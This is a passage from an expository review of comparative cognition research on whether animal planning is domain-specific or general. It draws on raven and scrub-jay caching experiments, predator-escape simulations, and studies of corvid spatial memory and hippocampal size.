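# Is animal planning specialised or general? Food caching, foraging, and the comparison of corvids with apes

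## What it means for planning to be specialised or general

Comparative psychologists have argued for about a century over whether animals plan. In the 1910s Wolfgang Köhler watched chimpanzees stack boxes to reach a hanging banana, and noted that the boxes and banana were always in view together. He proposed a harder test, in which an ape would have to fetch boxes from one room to reach a banana in another, but he never ran it. Experiments of this kind began more than eighty years later, as Kabadayi (2017) recounts in *Planning and inhibition in corvids*. Most successes have come from great apes and corvids (the crow family, which includes ravens and jays). Much of the current dispute is about how far this ability extends in these animals.

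Western scrub-jays cache food, meaning they hide it and come back for it later. Raby, Alexis and Dickinson (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, let jays learn that they would get breakfast in one room and none in another. When the birds could cache food in the evening, they put more in the room without breakfast.

Ten years later, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath taught ravens that a stone of a certain size would release a reward from an apparatus. The next day, with the apparatus gone, the birds could take one object from a tray in a different place. The ravens mostly took the stone and still had it when the apparatus came back fifteen minutes later.

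The jays' and ravens' feats may each come from a narrow mechanism that evolved for one ecological job, or from a capacity for planning that works on any problem. Jays naturally store food, so they may have inherited a mechanism that provides for the next day's breakfast and does nothing else. Ravens do not habitually use tools in the wild, so it is harder to see which inherited routine would make a raven keep a stone.

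### The terms

Planning means choosing an action now because of its expected effect on a goal that the animal can reach only later or elsewhere. Psychologists also use the word more broadly. An older definition that Kabadayi quotes, “predetermination of a course of action aimed at achieving some goal”, would include Köhler's box-stacking apes. The narrower sense suits the animal debate better because it excludes cases in which seeing the goal could prompt the behaviour.

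Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, point out that an animal may hoard food for the winter without ever having lived through one. The hoard helps it later, but the animal need not have stored the food because it expected winter. They also describe an experiment in which rats kept storing food at places in a maze where it repeatedly spoiled or disappeared. The rats avoided those places when they came to collect, so they had evidently learned where food would be lost, but this did not change where they stored it.

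A domain is a class of problems that an animal faces, such as storing food or finding a route. An adaptive specialization is a cognitive mechanism that natural selection shaped for one recurring problem and that has little use outside it. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) gives the example of a species with a very strong spatial memory for retrieving stored food but no enhanced abilities in other contexts.

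A module is a mental subsystem that takes in one kind of information and gives one kind of output, largely independently of the rest of the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 account most biologists still follow, added that a module works fast and automatically, develops reliably without explicit learning, and is not affected by beliefs. The standard example is an optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

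"Adaptive specialization" refers to a mechanism's origin, while "module" refers to how it operates. A practised chess player responds quickly and without effort, much as a Fodorian module would, even though humans did not evolve to play chess. Burkart and colleagues call such learned routines secondary modules, and conclude that speed and ease are not enough to identify an evolved specialization in animals.

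Executive functions are control processes used in many tasks. They include working memory, which keeps information available for a short time, inhibition of impulses, and switching attention. A raven that passes over a piece of food to take a stone needs inhibition, and so does a low-ranking bird that holds back while a dominant one feeds. Planning can use these shared processes and still be specialised, because a mechanism that plans only caching could draw on the same working memory that the animal uses for everything else. Planning is domain-general when a single mechanism can work on many kinds of problem, including ones that the species never met in its evolution.

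### Two meanings of “domain”

Some authors use "domain" for a type of mental ability. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) analysed how seven primate species performed on 17 tasks in four such domains: inhibition, memory, transposition (keeping track of a hidden object when its container moves) and support (judging whether pulling a surface will bring the food with it). None of these domains is an ecological task. A monkey may need memory both to find fruit and to recognise a rival.

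Whether an ability counts as specialised can depend on what the word means, as a study of pinyon jays shows. These birds store food, and caching species sometimes leave a store for months. In *The domain specificity of intertemporal choice in pinyon jays*, Stevens, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) tested whether such patience extends beyond caching. They measured how much each bird cached and how well it waited for a better reward in a laboratory choice test. The two measures were not correlated, and getting the birds to cache more did not make them more patient in the test. Stevens and colleagues treat caching and the choice test as two domains, so by their definition the patience involved in caching is domain-specific.

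Researchers can also sort the same tasks by type of ability. Both tasks require giving up something now for something later, so they belong to one domain, and the result doesn't show whether that domain is separate from memory or reasoning. If anything, it casts doubt on whether "patience" is a single ability. Had the two measures agreed, an ecologist would have reported a general tendency to save for the future, while a researcher who sorts by ability could have reported one specific faculty that works in two settings. The ecological meaning is more useful for studying planning, because the rival accounts of the jays and the ravens differ on which problems a mechanism can handle.

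### Three ways for a mechanism to be general

“General”, like “domain”, is ambiguous. It can mean that the same mechanism is used for several problems, that the mechanism can handle new content, or that its output can serve any goal the animal has. A mechanism may be general in one of these ways and narrow in the others.

Associative learning, by which an animal comes to expect one event on the strength of another, is a good example of one kind of mechanism that serves many problems. A common formal account is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. After each trial the predictive strength V of a cue changes by

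ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

where λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α and β set the speed of learning for the cue and the outcome. The animal learns most when the outcome surprises it and stops learning when the cues already predict the outcome in full. *Darwin in Mind*, a critique of evolutionary psychology from 2011, notes that this rule explains results from foraging in honeybees, avoidance in goldfish and inference in humans. The equation has no term for food or danger. It also has no step that starts from a later goal and works back to a present act, so a learning mechanism can serve any number of problems without being a planner.

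A mechanism can handle new content and still be specialised. A rat that falls ill after eating readily learns to avoid the taste, even if no rat has met that taste before. Rats do not readily learn to connect a sound with nausea, so the mechanism works for almost any flavour but for very little else.

Planning can also be specialised or general in the goals it serves. A person who can work out a route can use that ability to reach a shop or to avoid someone. A bird that works out routes only when it is collecting seeds has a mechanism with a single use, however good the routes are. The raven experiments provide little evidence on this point because every task ended in a food reward. Besides the stone task, Kabadayi and Osvath gave the birds a token that they could later exchange with a person, which changed the means but not the goal. Success at both tasks is evidence that the birds can plan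 for more than one problem and with unfamiliar objects. Neither task tested whether a raven could plan in the same way for warmth or safety.

Flexibility within one domain does not amount to generality in any of these ways. Digging wasps are at the rigid end. They measure a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside, and if interrupted, they have to start the whole sequence again, according to Burkart and colleagues. Jays are far more flexible, adjusting their caching and recovery to the kind of food, how long it has been stored and the rank of any bird that watched them hide it. But a rule with several inputs could produce all of that variety and still address only one problem, keeping stored food safe and edible.

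Suddendorf and Corballis cite the regent honeyeater, an Australian bird that feeds on nectar. These birds easily learn to avoid a place where they have just fed and to return after a long interval, which fits the rate at which flowers refill. They do poorly when an experimenter reverses the arrangement. A honeyeater can learn about any number of new places, but its learning relies on a built-in assumption about how nectar refills. Researchers can discover this only by changing the problem, not by watching the bird among flowers.

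### The main positions

David Premack, a psychologist known for teaching symbols to chimpanzees, made the specialist case in *Human and animal cognition* (2007). He argued that animal competences are mainly adaptations that serve a single goal, whereas human competences are domain-general and serve many. A jay that plans skilfully for its breakfast is consistent with this view, because the skill serves the single goal of getting food. Refuting the view would require an animal that uses the same planning ability for a second, unrelated goal.

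Suddendorf and Corballis came to a related conclusion from the study of memory. They coined the term "mental time travel" for the human ability to relive past events and imagine future ones, and in 2007 they found no convincing evidence of it in any other species. They thought instinct, learned associations and general knowledge could account for the known cases of animals preparing for the future, though great apes might have a limited precursor of human foresight. Suddendorf had earlier borrowed the phrase "laser-beam cognition" for brilliant feats that are confined to one domain. Corballis later moved away from the claim of human uniqueness, according to Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence*.

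Literary Hub's *Instinct vs. Insight* describes the kind of failure that sustains such doubts. Two dolphins, Bob and Toby, had to put a weight into an apparatus and also bring a stick to it. They dropped the weight in and then raced off for the stick, but the door kept shutting before they returned. They gave up instead of fetching the stick first, which would have solved the problem.

Kabadayi lists the conditions that the sceptics Suddendorf and Corballis set out in a 2010 paper for a convincing test of planning. Experimenters should use single trials and novel problems, separate the planning act from its consequence in time and space, and draw the problems from a range of domains. Two demands matter most in the later dispute. The animal must have no predisposition for the task, and it must succeed on the first trial.

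A test of general planning should avoid a species' predispositions, because success at something the species does by nature may reflect an inherited routine. New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, and they use tools even when raised with no other bird to watch, so a crow that saves a tool would be weaker evidence of general planning than a raven that does. However, an animal may be predisposed to some parts of a task and not others. The ravens were not natural tool users or barterers, but they kept the stones and tokens by caching them, which ravens do naturally.

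First trials matter because animals can learn from rewards in later ones. An animal that has brought back the right tool nine times and eaten each time may choose it on the tenth from habit. Suddendorf and Corballis raised this objection to a 2006 experiment in which bonobos and orangutans saved tools for later. The same tools were correct throughout, so the apes could simply have learned to return with those. Counting only first trials leaves little data, because each animal has just one per task. If one of four objects is useful, a single animal choosing at random succeeds a quarter of the time, but five animals would all succeed only about once in a thousand. Success on the first trial rules out learning during the planning trials, but the animal may already have come to value the object in training.

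Human children can meet the standard by the age of four. They choose the right key for a box they have never seen, using what they learned from similar boxes and keys in other places.

Kabadayi and Osvath designed their raven study with these conditions in mind, and they concluded that ravens are “domain-general planners on par with apes”. Markus Böckle, a Cambridge psychologist who was not involved, told Scientific American that the study was the first clear evidence in any animal besides humans that planning can transfer to other behaviours. The study's conclusion is broad, given that it rests on two tasks. Kabadayi was more careful in his thesis, where he wrote that ravens resembled apes in their behaviour but that the underlying mechanisms might differ.

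Burkart and colleagues propose that the minds of humans and other vertebrates combine evolved modules with skills that individuals build through general learning and problem-solving, and that the proportions vary by species.

### Evidence that could decide between them

One of the four kinds of evidence that bear on the dispute is whether differences between species follow their ecology. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a 2020 paper in the specialist tradition, argues that skills such as tool use and perspective-taking evolve independently under particular pressures, and that many species excel at one skill but do badly at others. If planning is like that, it should appear only in species whose way of life called for it.

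In transfer tests, researchers check whether an ability that an animal shows in one domain also appears in another, for which the animal has no evolved predisposition. They can also give many tasks to many individuals and see whether the same ones do well throughout. In humans they do, and a single statistical factor, g, typically explains around 40% of the variation in test scores. The last common ancestor of corvids and apes lived about 320 million years ago and very probably could not plan in this way, so any planning that they share very probably evolved separately in each lineage.

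No author has made every prediction in the table below. Several entries are simply what a position implies.

| Evidence | Premack | Suddendorf and Corballis | Kabadayi and Osvath | Burkart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species differences that follow ecology | Strong: each species excels where its own goal requires it | Strong for instinctive preparation; flexible foresight absent or rudimentary outside humans | Incomplete: some species plan well at tasks foreign to their ecology | Present for evolved modules, alongside differences in general ability |
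| Transfer tests | Failure when the goal changes | Failure on first trials with novel problems | Success on first trials in more than one domain | Success in some species, to varying degrees |
| Correlations between tasks | Weak between tasks that serve different goals | Possible, but shared learning or memory could explain them | Positive between planning tasks in different domains | Positive, with much variation left over for specific skills |
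| Separate origins | Similar feats, each serving its own narrow goal | Precursors likelier in apes; corvid feats probably belong to caching | Flexible planning evolved independently in corvids and apes | General ability can evolve in more than one lineage |

Transfer tests distinguish most clearly between the positions, so much of the debate has centred on experiments in which a few ravens chose from a tray of objects. Correlations between tasks are weaker evidence, because a bird with good inhibitory control may do well at two tasks even if it plans for each with a separate mechanism. The mixed model is the hardest of the four to refute, because it allows for some success and some failure on almost any task. It can be tested only if researchers predict in advance how much of each a given species should show.

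## Why natural selection might favour narrow rules, a general planner or both

Planning takes brain tissue, energy and time, so natural selection will favour it only where its benefits outweigh these demands. Whether they do depends largely on how often the same problems return and how quickly an animal has to respond to them.

### The case for narrow rules

If a problem recurs in the same form for thousands of generations, selection can favour an inherited rule for solving it. Young cats respond to small moving objects with parts of their hunting behaviour, without having to work out that such objects may be food. Such a rule works the first time it is needed. Burkart and colleagues point out that chance can determine whether an individual acquires a learned skill, which makes learned skills less dependable.

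Rules are also fast. According to *A short natural history of mental time travels*, a 2024 review, most things a fish can see are already within striking range. Fish escape using the Mauthner pathway, a brain circuit that triggers an extremely quick response. A fish that stopped to compare routes would often react too late.

Narrow mechanisms need little brain tissue, and insects and fish have some sophisticated skills with very small brains. An animal can also be strong in one domain without being strong in others, as food-storing birds are in spatial memory. Hyenas do as well as the larger monkeys and apes on social problems, but Burkart and colleagues found no evidence that hyenas match them in other domains. Marmosets and their relatives outperform capuchin and squirrel monkeys in social cognition but do worse on physical problems.

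The last argument for narrow rules is that, if the mind consists of separate parts, selection can add, remove or alter one without disturbing the rest. A change that improves a bird's memory for hidden seeds would not affect its response to hawks. With a single general mechanism, an improvement for one task might make another worse.

This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that separate behaviours depend on separate parts of the brain. Burkart and colleagues report that evidence for such a one-to-one match is rare, even in the simple nervous systems of invertebrates. New functions seem to arise mostly through the reuse of existing neural tissue. Brains also reorganise during development and after damage, which fits poorly with the idea that each part has a fixed, separate function. If several behaviours share the same tissue, changing one may well affect the others, and narrow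 rules lose much of the advantage this argument claims for them. The arguments that narrow rules are fast and use few resources do not depend on how the brain is divided.

### What a general planner has to overcome

A hungry bird can see hundreds of things, but nearly all are irrelevant to its next meal. A general planner has to find the few that matter without examining all the others. Cognitive scientists call this difficulty the frame problem.

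An animal that plans then has to choose among options whose number grows very quickly with each step. With b possible actions at each of n steps, there are bⁿ sequences to compare. Five actions over six steps give 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences, and four more steps bring the total to almost ten million. If a bird could evaluate a hundred sequences a second, the six-step problem would still take more than two and a half minutes, which is too long when a hawk is attacking. A stored rule takes about as long to apply whether it triggers two steps or twenty.

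Learning could reduce the number of sequences worth considering, but it is slow when the relevant events are rare. A young bird may meet a particular predator only a few times, and it cannot learn from a fatal mistake. Learned behaviour may also serve an animal badly in the long run. People's strong liking for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to good meals, but it can harm people with an unlimited supply.

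Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, dispute the conclusion of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that general mechanisms “achieve generality only at the price of broad ineptitude”. Chiappe and MacDonald accept that a complete blank slate could not work, since it would have no problems to solve and no way to tell when it had solved one. But they argue that evolved motives provide both. For a hungry child, the problem is hunger, and it is solved when the hunger ends. The motive leaves the solution open, so the child can cry for a parent, repeat something that worked yesterday or make a plan.

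Burkart and colleagues describe further biases that steer general learning. Some direct attention, so an animal looking for berries may notice small red things, while the same animal fleeing a hawk may notice only places to hide. Others affect what an animal learns; monkeys, for example, learn to fear snakes much more readily than flowers. Social biases also do much to steer learning. Young animals follow their mothers and take an interest in whatever others are handling, and young orangutans avoid objects they have not seen a familiar animal touch. Adults are good models because they have at least survived to adulthood.

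Biases like these can shrink a search. If they rule out three of the five actions at each of the six steps, the 15,625 sequences fall to 2⁶ = 64. They also make the planner less general, since it will tend to overlook solutions that its biases steer it away from. A steered planner still differs from a module, because a module can fix the whole path from signal to behaviour, while a bias affects only one stage.

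### Unpredictable environments and the cost of a large brain

General mechanisms are most useful for problems that a species has not met before. Cosmides and Tooby hold that selection can build adaptations only to conditions that recur across many generations, which makes it hard to see how selection could favour a general mechanism. Chiappe and MacDonald reply that a mechanism is an adaptation if it contributed to reproduction often enough, even if it solved a different problem each time. This is possible because species keep meeting new problems, even though any particular one may occur only once.

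One argument that natural selection favours flexible behaviour rests mainly on the climate in which humans evolved. Pollen from European sites shows repeated swings between dense, moist forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years. Some of the changes took only decades, and the largest increases in human brain size coincided with the largest swings. The match in timing is suggestive, but the slower shifts are weak support for the argument. Flexible behaviour helps an animal when conditions change within its lifetime or when it moves. When a change takes a century, most animals live and die in much the same climate, and selection can adjust an inherited rule a little in each generation.

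Ravens fit that description, since they live in habitats ranging from arctic tundra to cities. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some of his ravens got it by repeatedly pulling up a length of string with the beak and holding it down with a foot. The sequence was new, though each movement may be innate. Chiappe and MacDonald take this as evidence of general problem-solving. It is weaker evidence of planning in the narrow sense, because the ravens could see the meat throughout.

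The cognitive buffer hypothesis extends the argument to animals in general. It proposes that a large brain helps an animal cope with change by inventing and learning new behaviour. Observers report more unusual ways of getting food in bird groups with relatively larger forebrains. For example, house sparrows have set off the sensors that open bus station doors, and crows have used cars to crack nuts. Larger-brained species are also more likely to establish themselves in new regions, and Burkart and colleagues cite studies that found this pattern in birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles.

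These correlations support flexibility more than planning. A sparrow that opens an automatic door may have flown past the sensor by accident and learned from the result. Much of the wider argument also relies on the general factor, g. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) regard g as a statistical abstraction and not a trait whose evolution needs explaining.

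Even if a large brain does help protect an animal, that benefit doesn't explain why so few species have evolved one, since almost any animal would benefit from a better memory or a quicker grasp of what a predator's tracks mean. Burkart and colleagues look for an explanation in the disadvantages of large brains. Brains use a great deal of energy, especially in growing animals, and large ones take longer to mature. In a species that unavoidably loses many animals to predators, a long childhood would leave too few young alive to breed.

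Burkart and colleagues favour the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which concerns what an animal gains from a larger brain. Extra brain tissue helps only if the animal turns it into useful skills, and an animal that learns from others does so more reliably than one that learns alone. Selection should therefore favour larger brains more readily in species with many opportunities for social learning. In birds and primates, species that innovate more also tend to show more social learning.

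Octopuses use tools and have unusually large brains for invertebrates, yet most live alone, die young and have many predators. Social learning is very unlikely to have provided enough benefit to sustain those brains. This is evidence against treating social learning as a requirement for a large brain, although it may still make one easier to sustain. Whether octopuses plan remains uncertain, because flexible behaviour is not proof of foresight.

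### A worked example

An invented example shows how these benefits and drawbacks can combine. Suppose a species faces four recurring problems and m novel ones, and gains 5 units from solving any of them. An inherited rule solves its own problem 90% of the time, is useless for anything else and subtracts 1 unit. A general planner solves any problem 60% of the time and subtracts 10 units.

Each rule nets 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 units, so an animal with four rules and no planner nets 14, however many novel problems (m) it meets. An animal with only a planner gains 3 units per problem and nets 3(4 + m) − 10, or 2 + 3m. An animal that has both, and uses the planner only for novel problems, nets 14 + 3m − 10, or 4 + 3m.

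| Novel problems (m) | Rules alone | Planner alone | Rules and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| 6 | 14 | 20 | 22 |

Rules alone do best with up to three novel problems, and the mixture does best with four or more. The planner alone always scores 2 units less than the mixture. On each recurring problem, a rule yields 1.5 units more than the planner would and uses only 1, so it is worth keeping.

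The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the planner could reuse tissue that the animal already had for another purpose, it might require 5 units instead of 10, and the mixture would start to do best at two novel problems. Social learning might raise the planner's success rate from 60% to 80%. Inherited rules would then gain only half a unit more than the planner on each recurring problem, less than they require, and the planner alone would do best with three or more novel problems.

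The example also assumes that the animal always knows which problems are familiar. In the original version, the mixture no longer does better than the planner alone if sorting the problems takes more than 2 units. The animal must also judge whether a rule is relevant to the problem it faces, and if it judges wrongly, following an old rule may expose it to a new kind of danger.

### Inherited and learned modules

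Burkart and colleagues think that most vertebrates have some such mixture. The evolved modules, which they call primary, develop in much the same form throughout a species. Secondary modules, like the chess player's practised responses, begin with general learning, guided by the biases described above. Their content depends on the individual's experience.

Chimpanzees also seem to have secondary modules, which are learned skills that practice has made as fast and automatic as evolved ones. Chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. An observer who saw only a practised adult could easily mistake this learned response for an evolved one.

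If groups of the same species live in similar conditions but have different skills, those skills are more likely to be learned than to come from primary modules. It is less safe to infer a primary module from a skill that a whole wild population shares, because its members may all face the same problems and learn the same answers. Researchers can also follow young animals to see whether a skill appears fully formed or improves through watching and practice. Cross-fostering, in which one species raises the young of another, gives the clearest evidence. If the young develop behaviour typical of their foster species and not their own, that behaviour cannot come from a primary module.

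Planning can produce habits. An animal that enters a new territory might at first plan a path that avoids a predator's den and reaches an insect nest. If the den and the nest stay where they are, the animal can soon follow the same path without planning. Planning would remain useful only where the best action kept changing.

### When looking ahead beats habit

*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) used computer simulations to find out where that is. A simulated prey animal had to make at least fourteen moves across a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. A predator, which moved one and a half times as fast on average, chased the prey three-quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise.

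For prey that planned, the program searched a branching tree of the prey's possible moves and the predator's likely responses before every move, up to 5,000 simulated states. Prey that relied on habit picked a complete path from a stock of successful ones and followed it to the end, wherever the predator went. In Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020), MacIver compares habit to continuing to type an old password for a while after changing it.

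The first simulations represented open water, with no obstacles and a visual range of one to five cells. Average prey survival never exceeded about 10%. Seeing farther improved survival when the planner could explore 1,000 or 5,000 states, but made no significant difference with only 100, which was too few to make much use of the extra range. But habit did about as well as the deepest planning at every visual range, because nearly all the successful routes followed the edge of the grid. Mugan and MacIver (2018) had predicted this in *How sensory ecology affects the utility of planning*, based on an earlier version of the model, but had not yet tested it.

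To represent life on land, Mugan and MacIver added obstacles that blocked the view. They measured clutter as entropy, which is 0 for an empty grid, and generated twenty landscapes at each of ten levels of clutter.

| Simulated habitat | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|
| Open water, visual range of 1 to 5 cells | No significant difference at any range |
| Land with little clutter (entropy 0.0–0.3) | No significant difference |
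| Land with moderate clutter (0.4–0.6) | Planning clearly better |
| Land with heavy clutter (0.7–0.9) | No significant difference |

Survival also peaked at moderate clutter, though it averaged no more than about 45%. In these landscapes, the planning prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator away from routes the prey needed. No fixed path worked well, because the right move depended on where the predator had just gone. In heavy clutter there were few routes to choose from, so habit was again enough.

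Moderate clutter helped only prey that could see far. When Mugan and MacIver cut the visual range to between one and five cells in the landscapes with the most varied escape routes, planners did no better than long-sighted prey that relied on habit. Animals gained long-range vision when they moved onto land. A black disc 30 centimetres wide is visible from about 7 metres in coastal water and from hundreds of metres through air in daylight. Mugan and MacIver also compared the patterns of gaps between obstacles in their grids with those in real places. Planning helped most in landscapes resembling savanna, with open ground between clumps of cover, and gave no significant advantage in those resembling coral reefs or sparse seagrass.

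They also tried a mixture, in which the prey followed a habit in poorly connected parts of the landscape and switched to planning as it entered areas with many ways in and out. Its survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that planned every move. An animal may therefore get most of the benefit of planning by doing it only some of the time, as long as it can recognise when to plan. This partly answers the worry about sorting in the worked example, since the prey needed only a simple feature of the terrain to decide when to switch.

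The comparison gave the prey that relied on habit one advantage, because their habitual paths came from the planner's own successes and they never had to discover a good route. It therefore isolates the value of replanning during a chase but doesn't measure the value of planning a route for the first time. A real animal would have to get its habits from evolution, other animals or dangerous trial and error.

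In other ways the simulations favoured planning. The prey had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, and planning took no energy or time. Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that no real brain could run their planning method, which considers up to 4⁶ = 4,096 possibilities just to look six moves ahead. They expect real animals to use shortcuts, such as planning from one subgoal to the next, and note that planning easily gives way to habit under time pressure. The simulations therefore suggest where planning would be useful, but not whether its benefits would outweigh the energy and time it takes.

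The computation that planning requires may help explain why there is much less evidence of planning in reptiles than in mammals and birds, even though many reptiles have good eyesight and live in the same landscapes. The difference may also be partly because few researchers have looked, or because an animal close to the ground cannot see over the grass. But Mugan and MacIver lean towards the view that most reptiles cannot support the computation. Relative to body size, warm-blooded animals have brains ten to forty times larger than those of cold-blooded ones, and warmth makes neurons work faster.

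The simulated planner was also a specialist that could work out only escape routes. Its success shows that selection might favour looking ahead within one domain, not that it would favour a planner for every domain. Mugan and MacIver suggest that brain circuits for planning movements through space may have evolved first and later taken on other uses, such as making tools or dealing with social rivals. In that case, general planning could have evolved from a narrow kind more easily than from nothing.

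## Spatial memory in food-storing birds

Some birds hide food and find it again months later, and the memory they use is the best-documented specialization that helps an animal provide for the future. Clark's nutcracker, a corvid of high mountain forests in western North America, is an extreme case. In autumn a nutcracker pulls seeds from pine cones and packs up to 95 of them into a pouch under its tongue. It may fly 22 kilometres before burying them two or three centimetres deep, a few to a hole, spending less than half a minute on each cache. In a good year one bird can hide between 22,000 and 33,000 seeds in more than 7,000 places.

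By the time a nutcracker returns to a cache, snow may cover the ground and the plants beside the cache may have rotted away. Even so, conifer seeds make up 80–100% of the bird's winter diet, and most of them probably come from its stores. Balda and Kamil report in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* that young nutcrackers eat seeds their parents hid 9 to 11 months earlier.

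Field workers report that nutcrackers find seeds in about 80% of the holes they dig. That suggests a good memory but doesn't prove it, because an observer seldom knows which bird made a cache or whether disturbed soil revealed it. In *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, Brodin (2025) describes a more conclusive experiment with marsh tits. The birds hid sunflower seeds while a plastic cup covered one eye. In small songbirds, each eye sends its information to the opposite half of the brain. With the same eye covered, the birds found their seeds as usual, but when the experimenters moved the cup to the other eye, they did no better than random search. Smell, or a rule about where to look, would have worked equally well with either eye.

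Tits remember their caches for at least four to six weeks, as Smulders, Douglas and colleagues (2023) note in *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*. Nutcrackers in the laboratory have remembered theirs for up to 285 days.

### Four corvids and two kinds of memory

Four corvid species that live on and around the same Arizona mountains differ in how much they depend on stored food. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays live on hidden seeds through the winter and feed them to their young. Western scrub-jays and Mexican jays, which live lower down where winters are milder, do both less. Balda and Kamil predicted that the two species that depended most on stored seeds would have the best spatial memory.

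Researchers let nutcrackers, pinyon jays and scrub-jays hide seeds in sand-filled holes in the floor of a room, removed every sign of digging, and let the birds back in a week later. The birds did better than chance in 40 of 42 trials, and the two specialists, nutcrackers and pinyon jays, were significantly more accurate than the scrub-jays. Pinyon jays had put their seeds close together, so they might have done well by searching one small area. In a follow-up, each seed lay in one of four open holes, and pinyon jays made about 0.75 errors on average, compared with 1.5 expected from random searching. The specialists were also more accurate than scrub-jays and Mexican jays in a test that ran from 10 to 250 days, although their performance was only modest by 150 days.

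A species can do well in such a room without having a better memory if it is calmer in captivity, hungrier or keener to dig. In *Performance of 4 Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests*, Olson, Kamil, Balda and colleagues (1995) dealt with this problem by giving all four species two nearly identical tests on a computer screen.

In the first test, a bird pecked a red or green spot, went to the other end of the chamber to peck a yellow light, and came back to find both colours on the screen. It got food for choosing the colour it had not pecked earlier. Each correct choice lengthened the delay before the next choice by 0.1 seconds and each error shortened it by 0.2 seconds, so the delay would tend to settle where the bird was right two-thirds of the time. A longer delay therefore meant a better memory. In the second test, the bird had to remember the spot's position instead of its colour.

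| Species | Seeds one bird hides in a good autumn | Finding its own caches | Memory for colour | Memory for position on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's nutcracker | 22,000–33,000 | More accurate | No significant difference | Far better than the rest |
| Pinyon jay | Up to 26,000 | More accurate | No significant difference | Similar to the other jays |
| Western scrub-jay | About 6,000 | Less accurate | No significant difference | Similar to the other jays |
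| Mexican jay | Fewer than the specialists | Less accurate | No significant difference | Similar to the other jays |

Nutcrackers did better only when they had to remember a place, which points to a difference in spatial memory. If they were more intelligent, better motivated or more at ease in the chamber, they should have done better with colours too. If anything, the order in the colour test followed social life, with the two flock-living jays ahead. All four species store food, so the study is evidence about degrees of dependence on stored food, although *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) cites it as a comparison of caching with non-caching corvids.

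The pinyon jays don't fit the prediction. They store almost as many seeds as nutcrackers, yet on the screen they did no better than scrub-jays. The test also measured memory over seconds, while the birds' survival depends on memory over months. In *A comparison of four corvid species in a working and reference memory*, Gould-Beierle (2000) reported that scrub-jays did better than nutcrackers in a different maze, which required birds to remember both fixed and changing locations. Still, nutcrackers have not shown exceptional memory for other things. Two nutcrackers that learned to associate individual pictures with a left or right response learned a little over 500, while pigeons have learned about 800.

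This memory is specialised for spatial information but not for a single ecological task. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays also did better than the other two species at avoiding holes they had already emptied in a room where the experimenters, rather than the birds, had buried the food. Balda and Kamil concluded that the birds' spatial memory is not simply specialised for finding their own caches. The need to recover seeds may have driven its evolution, but a bird could use the same memory to return to a nest or avoid a hawk's perch.

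### The dispute over the hippocampus

The hippocampus is a brain structure that birds and mammals need for remembering places. Krebs, Sherry and colleagues (1989), in *Hippocampal specialization of food-storing birds*, measured the hippocampus in 52 birds from 35 species or subspecies. It was significantly larger, relative to brain and body size, in species that store food. This finding helped establish neuroecology, a field that uses an animal's way of life to predict how its brain works.

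Bolhuis and Macphail (2001), in *A critique of the neuroecology of learning and memory*, attacked both the finding and the approach. Macphail had long argued that all vertebrates learn by the same general mechanisms, and that species perform differently in tests because of factors such as motivation and apparatus. On that view, we can't infer how a nutcracker's memory works from its need to remember thousands of places. It might have the same kind of memory as any other bird and use it more.

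Researchers debated whether food-storing birds have a larger hippocampus and whether they have better spatial memory. The claim about hippocampal size seemed to fail when Brodin and Lundborg (2003), in *Is hippocampal volume affected by specialization for food hoarding in birds?*, found no significant correlation between food storing and hippocampal size in either corvids or parids (the family of tits and chickadees). Their dataset on these families was the largest assembled up to then.

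A year later Brodin joined a reanalysis that reached the opposite conclusion. In *Does hippocampal size correlate with the degree of caching specialization?*, Lucas, Brodin and colleagues (2004) calculated that the earlier tests had too little statistical power to settle the question. Even if storing accounted for 39% of the variation in hippocampal size, the test would have detected it only 54% of the time in corvids and 37% in parids. They also found that North American birds had smaller hippocampi than Eurasian ones. Once they controlled for continent, the correlation between storing and hippocampal size was significant in both families (p = 0.019 for corvids and 0.048 for parids, using species averages and correcting for body mass).

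This continental explanation rests on weak evidence. The parid result is only just significant at the 0.05 level, and nobody had predicted a difference between continents. One laboratory supplied almost all the North American corvid data and another almost all the Eurasian data, so the apparent effect of continent may partly reflect differences in how people measured brains. The North American corvid sample contained eleven birds, two of them scrub-jays. When researchers later measured more scrub-jays, they found that the species had one of the largest relative hippocampi of any corvid measured. This weakens the case for a continental difference, but it also fits poorly with the idea that the heaviest storers have the largest hippocampi.

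The evidence from parids has since become stronger. Brodin's 2025 figures cover ten species and give hippocampal volume per gram of body mass:

| Parids | Mean (mm³ per gram) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Species that do not store food | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| Intermediate storers | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Highly specialised storers | 2.25 | 0.31 |

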